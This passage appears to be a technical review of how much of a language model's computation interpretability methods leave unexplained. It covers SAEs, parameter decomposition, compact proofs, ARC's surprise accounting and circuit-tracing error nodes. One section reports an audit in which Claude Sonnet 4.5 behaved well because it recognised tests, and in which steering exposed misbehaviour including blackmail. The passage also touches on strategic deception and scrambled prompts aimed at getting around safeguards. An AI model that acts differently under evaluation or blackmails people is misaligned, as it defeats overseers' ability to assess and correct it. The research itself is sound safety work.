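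The other features are less firmly tied to the model. In Gemma 3 4B, the slopes of the transcoder and the MLP (how much each output changes when an input changes slightly) had a similarity of about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Neuron features alone scored the same 0.3, and the rest alone scored about 0.05. Most of the rest also changed when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start. Only about 22,000 of one transcoder's million features reappeared, which is roughly the number of neurons in the layer if each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately.

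This suggests that transcoders reduce their remainder partly by fitting patterns the model does not use, which would explain why a sparse selection of neurons, with a trained correction, preserves predictions better. The evidence counts against learning a new set of directions when the model already has a usable one. It does not count against sparse sums in general, because the output of a few active neurons is also a sparse sum of single directions.

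Transcoder features are sometimes better than neurons, though. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the best-matching transcoder feature and the best-matching neuron, then looked at the text that activated each one most. The feature was active on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, and the neuron almost never was.

### Splitting the weights

Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares the study of activations to understanding a program from its variables as it runs, without reading the source code. The company's alternative is parameter decomposition, which splits the model's weights. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple parts, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction:

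W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Training makes the parts sum to W as closely as possible, and Δ is the difference that remains. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that this requirement lets researchers always recover the real model from its parts. However, Δ makes the sum exact whether or not the parts are right, as an SAE's remainder does.

The parts also have to account for the model's behaviour. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits 24 matrices of a 67-million-parameter language model into about 10,000 working parts. For each token, a second network estimates how important each part is, and on average it gives about 205 parts some importance. During training, the method removes combinations of supposedly unimportant parts and penalises any change in the model's predictions. It chooses some combinations at random and finds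 others by searching for the most damaging ones.

This search matters because parts can cancel. If one part adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, deleting both changes nothing, so both would seem unimportant under a simpler method. Deleting either one alone changes the output by 3.

The results show where the unexplained part goes. The right-hand column gives the fraction of the original training compute that the model had used when it reached the same loss.

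| What runs | Loss | Compute equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Leaving out Δ degrades performance by only 0.01. Leaving out the parts with zero importance degrades it by another 0.22. So most of the unexplained behaviour has moved from a separate remainder into the parts that the explanation of a given token leaves out. A researcher can at least inspect those parts, which are weights of the real model in a simple form, but the explanation of the token is still incomplete.

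The decomposition is also fragile. After 20 steps of searching for the most damaging combination of deletions, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but they accept that the decomposition is not robust to the longer search. Their method preserved predictions better than transcoders with the same number of active parts when each was trained on its usual objective. This advantage disappeared when both were trained on the same objective, although their method still performed better on objectives it had not been trained on.

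### The defence of sparse sums

Sparse sums have produced many features that people can recognise and use. Even the essay that argues against the strong hypothesis reports that SAEs helped in studying how small models handle relative clauses. Its author works on SAEs and thinks they can be worthwhile even if the strong hypothesis is false.

The form is also restrictive, which makes its successes informative. A rich enough form can fit anything, as Shaikh showed by fitting data points that spelled the word HUMBUG. Even a channel of 24 numbers only moves part of the remainder into those numbers, where it stays unexplained until someone works out what they mean.

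A defender of sparse sums can add that, with enough features, they can express most of the proposed exceptions. Evenly spread variation seems to be the only one they largely cannot express, and the evidence that models depend on it is indirect. This is a good reply to the claim that sparse sums have failed altogether, but a weaker one to the claim that they are inefficient, since an SAE that uses half its active features on a dense component will miss other things.

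### Telling a wrong form from a small dictionary

The fairest comparison gives each method the same total number of weights and the same number of active values per token. If the form is wrong, neither a larger dictionary nor a better encoder should reduce the remainder much, even on a narrow subject. But a small addition, such as a dense channel, should reduce it on new text. The addition should also look the same after retraining, which would make it unlikely to be an accident of the fit.

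The candidates predict different patterns in the remainder itself:

- A dense component should make the remainder vary mainly along a few directions, which stay the same from one subject to another.
- With evenly spread variation, the error should fall as the SAE uses more active features but hardly at all as the dictionary grows.
- Tiling a curve should leave the largest errors between the values that neighbouring features cover.
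- Cross-layer superposition should make the remainders of successive transcoders point in similar directions.

Economists test for misspecification by looking for patterns in a residual, though a pattern can have more than one cause. An evenly spread part of the remainder could also be noise, so researchers would have to change that part and see whether the model's predictions change consistently. An artificial model with a known form would offer a clearer test.

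## Whether a claim may rest on a partial explanation

The remainder is unlikely to disappear soon, so researchers have to decide what they can claim about a model while part of it stays unexplained. Some hold that a finding stands, however large the remainder is, if it can be used to predict or change the model's behaviour on held-out tests, which played no part in producing the finding. Others hold that the remainder counts against any claim about the whole model, because the unexplained part may do something the finding doesn't reveal.

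### Judging an explanation by its use

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why the company's interpretability team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring progress by how much error the SAEs left at a given sparsity, but later concluded that it had learned little this way. Zero error would have been excellent but seemed out of reach, and nobody knew how to tell from a smaller nonzero error what an SAE was good for.

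The team learned more by trying SAEs on concrete tasks. It had expected classifiers built on a few SAE features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but mostly they did not (a later section covers one such comparison, on harmful requests). SAEs also did poorly at removing knowledge from models, but they were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. The team doesn't rule out that more ambitious methods will work one day, but it wants to judge those too by how much they help on tasks, rather than by approximation error.

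Its main example comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0% because the model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Researchers at Anthropic used a single pair of contrasting prompts to compute a steering vector, a direction in activation space that they could subtract to suppress this recognition. Misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8%. SAE features worked no better than this one direction. The researchers had shown that the 0% result was falsely reassuring, even though they understood very little of what was going on inside the model.

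The 8% figure is less certain than the finding that 0% was wrong. The chosen steering vector led the model to blackmail someone, but Google DeepMind reports that several others did not, even though they completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test. We therefore can't tell which vector reveals the true rate from how well it suppresses that recognition, and a vector might also cause misbehaviour as a side effect. The team accepts that its tasks can mislead. For example, a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" would do well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically.

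### A precise estimate with most of the variance unexplained

Statisticians routinely accept large residuals. Suppose 5,000 people, picked at random, receive a drug and 5,000 others receive a placebo. The drug lowers blood pressure by 3 points, while pressure varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 for reasons that nobody in the trial measures. The drug then accounts for 3² × ¼ = 2.25 of a total variance of about 227, or 1%. The standard error of the estimated effect is

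15 × √(1/5,000 + 1/5,000) = 0.3

so the trial puts the effect at 3 points, give or take 0.6, with 99% of the variance unexplained. Doctors could act on that estimate without knowing anything more about the causes of high blood pressure.

They could do so because chance decided who got the drug, which makes the unmeasured causes equal in the two groups on average. If doctors had instead given the drug to people whose pressure was already 5 points higher, the estimate would be −3 + 5 = +2, and the drug would seem to raise blood pressure. The standard error would still be about 0.3 and the explained share would still be below 1%, so neither figure would reveal the mistake. In general, if the outcome is βX + U, where X is the measured cause and U is everything else, a regression on X estimates

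β + Cov(X, U) / Var(X)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities move together. The size of U limits only the precision of the estimate. The bias depends on whether U moves together with X.

Researchers who steer a model can get the same protection that the trial provides by running the same prompts with and without the steering vector. They can then trust the average effect on prompts of that kind, even if the unexplained remainder is very large.

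Knowing the average effect accurately helps much less with rare outcomes. If the treated group has an average blood pressure of 127 and the unexplained variation follows a normal distribution, about 1 person in 5,000 will be above 180. Now suppose that 1 person in 500 has a condition that adds 100 points, and that the rest vary slightly less, so the total variance stays the same. The trial would give practically the same estimate of the drug's effect and the same share of variance explained, but about ten times as many people would be above 180. An auditor's claim that a model almost never does something dangerous is also about rare outcomes, so whether it is true depends on how the variation the audit left unexplained is distributed.

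### Good internal representations that did not help correct errors

A finding can also pass a test of prediction but fail a test of control. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 short descriptions of patients to Qwen 2.5 7B. Physicians had judged 144 of the cases hazardous, and the model's answers flagged 65 of those, or 45%. A linear probe on the model's activations did far better, scoring the hazardous case higher in 98.2% of random pairs of one hazardous and one harmless case.

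The researchers then tried to use the model's internal information to correct its answers. They also tested Steerling-8B, a model built to route its computation through tens of thousands of named concepts.

| Intervention | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress hazard-related concepts | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Suppress random concepts | Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
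| Set 20 hazard-related SAE features to their level in detected cases | Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Add the average difference between detected and missed cases at layer 22 | Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| The same at layer 23, twice as strongly | Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Even the best intervention left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. The hazard-related concepts in Steerling-8B worked no better than random ones.

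Basu and colleagues' study has several weaknesses that make the gap between what the probe detects and what the model answers look larger than it is. When they used a better method of classifying the model's free-text answers, the model's measured detection rate rose from 45% to 73%. The cases also came from two sources, one with 132 hazards among 200 cases and the other with 12 among 200, so a probe that could only tell the sources apart would score about 83%. They also trained their own SAE on only about 63,000 tokens, and it used 1,455 features per token, while public SAEs typically use about 50. They suggest that later layers compensated for the changes they made to the SAE's features, but changes that were too weak would give the same result.

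The study is still a good warning against assuming that a feature controls whatever it correlates with. Of the SAE's features, 3,695 were significantly associated with hazards, and changing the top 20 changed no outcomes. This doesn't refute the pragmatic view, which requires this kind of test. The probe may also be useful as an independent alarm that sends doubtful cases to a person, as Basu and colleagues propose.

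### The case for complete understanding

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the older goal of understanding networks fully. Its author compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, where each run yields little information and the resulting picture may be wrong. A programmer who opens a debugger often discovers at once that several assumptions were false. Looking inside the model matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a scheming model acts just like one that isn't scheming.

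The essay also argues that a fix nobody understands can stop working without warning once models change. People who know why a fix works have a better idea of what would break it. Steering against test recognition could fail like this, since a future model might recognise tests in a way the steering vector doesn't affect.

As evidence of progress, the essay compares a 2022 circuit for one simple behaviour with OpenAI's recent circuits. The 2022 circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. OpenAI's circuits explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also pass a somewhat stricter test, in which researchers replace everything outside the circuit with its average over general text. However, these circuits come from models that OpenAI trained from scratch to have sparse connections. The author also concedes that every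 existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest metrics anyone has come up with.

In the comments on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter objected that nobody can reach full understanding even one question at a time. Answering a single question about a model with certainty would require showing that no structure elsewhere in the model overturns the answer. That would mean explaining the remainder, or at least ruling out most of what it could contain. Another commenter replied that pragmatic tools are limited too. If developers select models that score well on a probe, they favour models whose problems the probe doesn't detect, whereas a developer who understands the cause of a problem could remove it.

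### Proofs that assume the worst of the remainder

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) replaced the held-out test with a mathematical proof. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy. For each model, they aimed to prove that its accuracy is at least some number b.

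To do this, the researchers write a program that reads a model's weights and computes b. They prove that b can't exceed the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are, and then run the program on the model in question. The proof consists of this general argument and the record of the run. The run is by far the longer part, so they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the run takes.

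The longest proof checks all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and gives the exact accuracy, while the shortest checks none and establishes only that the accuracy is at least 0%. Understanding the model allows a better trade-off between proof length and proven accuracy. Gross and colleagues found that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and then copies what it attends to. They used the way attention averages its inputs to prove that checking sequences with at most three different numbers is enough. This shortened the proof about 4-million-fold and lowered the proven accuracy only to 95.3%.

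Even shorter proofs simplify the model's attention scores, which determine how much weight each input gets. One simple pattern, in which larger inputs get higher scores, makes up almost all of the table of scores and is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern. A proof can therefore use this pattern alone, provided it allows for the remainder, which is everything else in the table.

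| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking numbers three at a time | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also simplify attention and the direct path from input to output | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the errors | 2²² | 0.0003% |

Gross and colleagues use a "pessimal ablation", which gives the unexplained part whatever values would hurt the model most, whereas an ordinary ablation would set it to zero or to its average. The true accuracy is 99.92% in every row of the table, so the drop from row to row measures what the researchers could no longer rule out, and by the bottom row they could rule out almost nothing.

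They tried 102 proof strategies and checked the approach on another 604 models that read sequences of other lengths. Strategies that left less of the model unexplained tended to be shorter. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, since a good one should lead to a short proof with a tight bound.

Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of the same type, the bound was tighter for models whose attention scores were closer to the single pattern. The clearest of these trends had an R² of 0.41, leaving 59% of the variation in the bounds unexplained. Part of the evidence for their strict method is thus a partial explanation of the kind acceptable under the pragmatic view.

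The method ran into trouble when Gross and colleagues tried to shorten the proofs further. The table of attention scores is the product of several matrices, and approximating each one separately would save computation. Each approximation had only a small error, but when they assumed the worst about how these errors combine, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proven accuracy became useless. They call this the problem of compounding structureless errors. They suspect that often there is no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in a real network, and without one they have to assume in the proof that the errors do.

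### How small errors add up across layers

Suppose the explained part of a 16-layer model favours the right answer by a margin of 11, and the unexplained part raises or lowers this margin by 1 at each layer. In the worst case, the unexplained part lowers the margin at every layer, by 16 in total, and the model gives the wrong answer. Nobody can prove that the model will answer correctly, because this case can't be ruled out.

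If the 16 changes behave like independent coin flips, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically about √16 = 4. The model goes wrong only if at least 14 of the 16 changes are negative, which happens in 137 of the 65,536 possible combinations, or 0.2% of the time.

The errors have the same size in both cases, but they differ in how much they move together. If eᵢ is the error at layer i, then

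Var(total) = sum of all Var(eᵢ) + sum of Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs with i ≠ j

For coin flips, every covariance is zero and the variance of the total is 16. If each pair of errors has a correlation of only 0.1, the covariances add 24 to the variance, and the model goes wrong about 4% of the time instead of 0.2%. So a small correlation that is hard to notice in any two layers can make failure about 20 times as likely.

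### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, concluded from it that proofs will never be practical for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* attributes this to the difficulty of proving that something has no structure. For example, almost everyone would guess that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but nobody has proved it. ARC therefore wants to rely on such guesses. Its "heuristic explanations" assume that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, and give a best estimate that can be revised if more is found. For the models that find the largest of four numbers, a visitor to ARC estimated the error terms instead of bounding them and came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs had.

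A best guess comes with no guarantee, so ARC needs another way to tell good explanations from bad ones. It uses surprise, which it measures in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a coin that lands heads has a surprise of 1 bit. ARC adds up two amounts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise left over given the explanation

An explanation costs bits for every detail of the network that it relies on and can't derive from anything else.

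ARC illustrates this with a circuit of logic gates that has eight true-or-false inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coins all landing heads, which is 256 bits of surprise. Suppose we then notice that the last gate is an OR gate. Specifying this takes 1 bit, because it could have been an AND gate. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so the surprise of each output falls to log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits.

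| What the explanation points out | Cost | Left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, how the NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND gate in one half matches an OR gate in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Together these facts imply that the two halves of the circuit always compute opposite values, so one of them is always TRUE and the OR gate always outputs TRUE. The pattern of NOT gates gives almost no net saving at first, since it takes 15 bits to describe and saves just over 15, but the full explanation depends on it.

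This method counts the remainder against an explanation without requiring a worst-case assumption about it. A researcher can always shrink the remainder by adding features, but those features also use bits, so they improve the explanation only if they save more bits than they use. The method also provides a stopping point, since ARC considers a model fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model.

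By January 2026, ARC had reached that point only for tiny models. It published *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, in response to the debate between pragmatic and ambitious researchers. ARC thinks the ambitious side has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models. One 10-parameter model in AlgZoo finds the second-largest of two numbers. ARC's explanation of it takes about 40 bits, over half of them for two pairs of coefficients that agree to about 1 part in 2,048. ARC used this near-agreement to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured one.

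ARC more or less understood a model with 32 parameters, but not one with 432. In the larger model, it worked out roughly what 5 of the 16 neurons do, which is mostly to track the largest number so far or the largest with one number left out. These descriptions are approximate, and ARC couldn't account for their errors, so it couldn't use them to get a good estimate of the model's accuracy. Even in a model this small, a partial explanation can leave a remainder that prevents us from making a claim about the whole model.

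### Estimates that compete with sampling

In 2025, ARC adopted a more practical goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as estimating a network's average behaviour from its weights, at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs would with the same amount of computation. This would be most useful for rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, and a tester would need about 10¹⁸ random runs to see it. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each one's probability separately with about a million runs and multiply the results.

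The estimate in this example also depends heavily on the three conditions being independent. If they always occur together, the probability of the catastrophe is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

ARC made progress on several mathematical test cases that year, and in May 2026 it published a full result for one of them. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study MLPs with random weights. They describe the distribution of activations at each layer by its averages, its covariances and some higher-order statistics, which measure how far it departs from a normal distribution. They calculate each layer's statistics from those of the layer before, without running the network on any input.

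This method beat sampling on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the events became rarer. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for a simplified class of networks and high enough precision, sampling takes longer by a factor proportional to the network's width.

This is progress on estimating rare events without waiting for them to happen. But random weights are the easiest case for a method that assumes there is no hidden structure, because no training process has made the parts work together. ARC acknowledges in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that its methods need to handle trained networks to be useful in practice. In a 2026 overview of ARC's research, a member of the group writes that they don't fully understand a single non-trivial example of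 finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate. He adds that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

### Whether the remainder may count as noise

In the example with 16 layers, the conclusion depends on the covariances between the errors. Gross and colleagues allow these to take their worst possible values, while ARC sets them to zero unless someone finds a reason not to. A held-out test includes their actual values on the test inputs, and anyone who extends its result to other inputs assumes that those values stay about the same.

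Some evidence supports treating small leftovers as noise. When Gross and colleagues deleted the part of the attention scores that depends on the order of the numbers, accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. Their worst-case error bounds were also far above the actual errors. If small errors usually combined in the most harmful way, such simplifications would greatly reduce accuracy.

This assumption may fail because training adjusts every layer according to its effect on the final output, so it can make many small contributions vary together whenever that lowers the loss. Cross-layer superposition, in which each layer adds a little of the same feature, would be one example. The parameter decomposition of Bushnaq and colleagues also performed much better when they removed supposedly unimportant parts at random than when they searched for the most damaging combination.

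ARC points out in the same overview that a network differs from the natural world because gradient descent has optimised the model's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimised nature's parameters in this way. The unmeasured causes of blood pressure in the drug trial did not develop in response to the trial, but a model's unexplained parts developed in the same training as the parts that researchers understand. Researchers who treat the unexplained parts as noise assume that training did not coordinate them in a way that matters for the claim. Those who reject that assumption need either evidence about the remainder or a bound that holds even if the remainder behaves in the worst possible way.

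## How much of a model's behaviour passes through the remainder

One way to study the remainder is to remove it and see what the model can no longer do. The loss in ability need not be proportional to the remainder's size.

### Removing error nodes from a grammar circuit

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied how the small model Pythia-70M makes a verb agree with its subject. They trained SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer. They wrote each activation as a sum of features plus a remainder, and treated each remainder as one more node in the model's computation.

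To find the nodes that matter, they used pairs of prompts that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They scored the model's preference between two verb forms with

m = log P(are) − log P(is)

and defined the indirect effect of a node as the change in m when the node takes the value it has on the other prompt. If m is −2 on "The teacher" and copying one node's value from "The teachers" raises it to −1, that node has an indirect effect of 1. Running the model once for every node would take too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients, which give the change in m for a small change in each node.

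The nodes with the largest effects form a circuit C. To test it, Marks and colleagues set every node outside the circuit to its average over the dataset and calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the average score of the full model and m(∅) is the score of the empty circuit, in which every node is set to its average. If the full model scores 4, the circuit 3.4 and the empty circuit 1, the faithfulness is (3.4 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 0.8.

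Circuits with fewer than 100 nodes achieved most of the model's performance, while circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 neurons to achieve half. The comparison was unfair because some of the nodes were error nodes, each of which is a whole vector and can hold far more information than one neuron. Marks and colleagues repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the residual stream error nodes severely disrupted the model and limited how well even large circuits could perform. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did less harm.

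The size of the remainders doesn't explain this difference. The table gives the range over the model's six layers. The rise in loss is the result of replacing the activation at a single layer with its reconstruction.

| Activation | Variance unexplained | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 8–17% | 0.01–0.05 |
| MLP output | 1–15% | 0.06–0.15 |
| Residual stream | 4–15% | 0.24–0.58 |

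The attention SAEs left the largest share unexplained but did the least damage. Attention and MLP outputs are each only one addition to the residual stream, so an error in one affects only that addition, while an error in the residual stream itself affects everything the later layers receive. Much of the extra damage from the residual stream SAEs may therefore come from where their remainder is, and doesn't necessarily mean that this remainder contains anything special.

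When Marks and colleagues instead kept every error node and removed a few of the circuit's most important nodes, the model could no longer do the task. So the remainder was necessary for good performance but not sufficient.

### The same grammar task in a larger model

A follow-up project repeated the experiment on Gemma-2 2B with SAEs from Gemma Scope. It used prompts such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must agree with "girls", not the nearer "assistants". Removing the residual stream's error nodes again did far more harm than removing the other error nodes.

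The project's researchers then noticed a problem with their faithfulness scores, which they had calculated as a ratio for each prompt and then averaged. When the model gives the two verbs nearly equal probability, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can be enormous. Suppose the full model scores 0.5, the empty circuit 0.4 and the circuit 1.4. The faithfulness is then 1/0.1 = 10, and if nine other prompts score 0.5 each, this one raises the average from 0.5 to 1.45.

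They therefore kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model favoured the right verb by more than about 55 to 1 (4 on a logarithmic scale). The average faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. Few prompts scored near this new average, since the circuit worked well on about half of them and failed almost completely on the rest. The drop doesn't show that the original scores were inflated, because Marks and colleagues define faithfulness as a ratio of averages, which a few prompts with tiny denominators can't distort in the same way.

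Next, the researchers set the residual stream's error nodes at the last word of the prompt to their averages in all but the last two layers, which gave a faithfulness of 0.13. They suspected that the error nodes helped to compute one feature, for plural subjects, at layer 18, but restoring that feature to its normal value didn't repair the damage. Restoring about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 raised faithfulness to between 0.75 and 0.9, depending on the variant of the experiment.

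Much of what the error nodes contribute to the choice of verb seems to pass through features that the SAEs find a few layers later. Someone looking at those features could see that the model had identified a plural subject, but not every step it took to do so. The evidence is weaker than it looks from the numbers, however, because features that record whether the subject is plural give the model most of the answer, so restoring them would help whichever route the damage had taken. The researchers also point out that another path could run through error nodes alone.

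They considered several explanations for what the error nodes contain:

- The nodes may hold unfinished versions of the later features, built up over several layers by cross-layer superposition. The researchers favoured this explanation.
- They may hold ordinary features that the SAEs missed. The researchers found it odd that about a dozen SAEs in a row would miss features for such a common task.
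- They may hold older, cruder mechanisms that the model learned early in training and never discarded. But removing the nodes seemed to do too much harm for a mere backup.

Damage from unnatural inputs may also contribute, but it can't be the full explanation. When the researchers gave an error node the value it had on the prompt with the other subject, the model's preference moved towards the other verb. The nodes must therefore contain information about the prompt.

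The researchers also warn that removing parts of a model can understate their importance, because later parts sometimes compensate, an effect they call self-repair. Removing the error nodes of a few neighbouring early layers left faithfulness between 0.8 and 1, but removing those of layers 11 to 18 together lowered it to about 0.3. An auditor who tested only a few layers at a time might have concluded that none of the early ones mattered. The effects also differ in sign, since the error node at layer 24 pushed the model towards the wrong verb.

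### Completeness and replacement scores

Removing error nodes shows how much a model depends on them, but it also changes the computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) keeps the error nodes in place and calculates how much each one influences the predicted word. Anthropic uses this method to produce its circuit diagrams.

They use cross-layer transcoders and hold the error nodes fixed at their values on the prompt. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and the scaling factors the model uses to normalise its activations. The interactions between features are then linear, so the input to each feature is exactly the sum of the contributions from earlier nodes.

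For each node, they take the absolute values of these contributions and divide by their sum, so that the shares add up to 1. If A is the table of shares, the influence of each node on every other one along paths of any length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. They summarise the result in two scores. The replacement score is the share of influence on the predicted word that starts at the prompt's tokens and not at error nodes. The completeness score takes the share of each node's direct input that comes from tokens and features, and averages it over the nodes, giving more weight to those with more influence on the prediction.

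Consider a graph with four nodes, namely a token, a feature, an error node and the predicted word. The feature gets 50% of its input from the token and 50% from the error node. The predicted word gets 80% from the feature and 20% from the error node. The only path from the token to the prediction goes through the feature, so

replacement = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40

For completeness, the predicted word has a weight of 1 and the feature has a weight of 0.8, its influence on the prediction:

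completeness = (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.67

Completeness is higher because it counts the feature's effect on the prediction even though half of the feature's own input is unexplained. The gap between the scores grows with path length. If every node in a chain gets 80% of its input from the previous node and 20% from an error node, completeness is 0.8 however long the chain is, but the replacement score falls to 0.64 after two steps and 0.41 after four.

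### What Anthropic measured

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest for the research model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

For one example prompt on the research model, cross-layer transcoders had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Ordinary transcoders, which write to one layer each, had scores of 0.78 and 0.37. The two tools accounted for almost the same share of each node's direct input, so the large difference in replacement scores probably comes from path length. On a different prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with ordinary ones.

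Shorter paths are easier to follow, but they may not match the model's own steps. On a prompt asking which country goes with Copenhagen, the ordinary transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In the same graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. The cross-layer transcoder merged the chain into features at the first layer, so the reinforcement was no longer visible. If the model does take the steps that the ordinary transcoders showed, the cross-layer transcoder improved its score partly by leaving them out.

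Ameisen and colleagues also ran the replacement model without error nodes. The largest replacement model built for the research model matched its most likely next token in about 50% of cases. They kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement would presumably be higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens. Some of the disagreement may also come from errors that accumulate over the layers. Still, on these prompts, a reconstruction error of about a ninth changed the top prediction about half the time.

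Averages can also hide prompts on which error nodes dominate. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, disguised with scrambled letters, to write malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the features for refusal became active. They attribute this to the prompt being so unlike typical text. People who try to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts, so the remainder may be largest on the text that matters most to an auditor.

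The part of a graph that a person reads leaves out even more. A full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the most influential nodes and count the rest as errors. For one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87. The default setting reduced it to 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, and a stricter setting reduced it to 27 nodes and 0.58. This extra loss comes from removing nodes, not from the transcoder's reconstruction, and the researchers could restore those nodes if someone had time to study them.

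### Whether the graph predicts what the model does

The scores are useful only if influence in the graph corresponds to influence in the model. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time on 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between the graph's influence and the measured effect was 0.72, so the graph predicts fairly well which features affect which others. But they tested only features, and the graph's estimate of an error node's influence could be less accurate.

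In a harder test, they changed activations in both the original model and its replacement, with error nodes included, and compared how the changes spread. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. Even with the best possible rescaling, this leaves about 36% of the squared change unmatched (1 − 0.8²). The mismatch grew much larger over further layers. The size of the change became especially inaccurate, more so with larger dictionaries, even though these had smaller reconstruction errors.

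Error nodes can't prevent this because they are fixed. Changing an early layer of the original model also changes what later transcoders fail to reconstruct, but the replacement's error nodes keep the values they had before the change. They make the graph exact for the original run but don't show how the remainder would change in a different run.

To change a prediction by suppressing a feature, the researchers often had to set it to a negative multiple of its normal value, because setting it to zero had too little effect. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism. If so, a safety measure that switches off a harmful feature could fail because the rest of the mechanism would still be active.

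### Results from November 2026

Zhuo and colleagues calculated both scores for four kinds of cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B, which differ in how they choose the active features. JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold. Per-Layer TopK keeps the ten strongest features at each of the 36 layers. Cross-Layer TopK keeps the 360 strongest across all layers, so it can use about 14 at the hardest layer and fewer than one at the last. Cross-Layer BatchTopK applies its limit across many tokens as well as all layers during training, then switches to fixed thresholds.

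| Method | Active features | FVU | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

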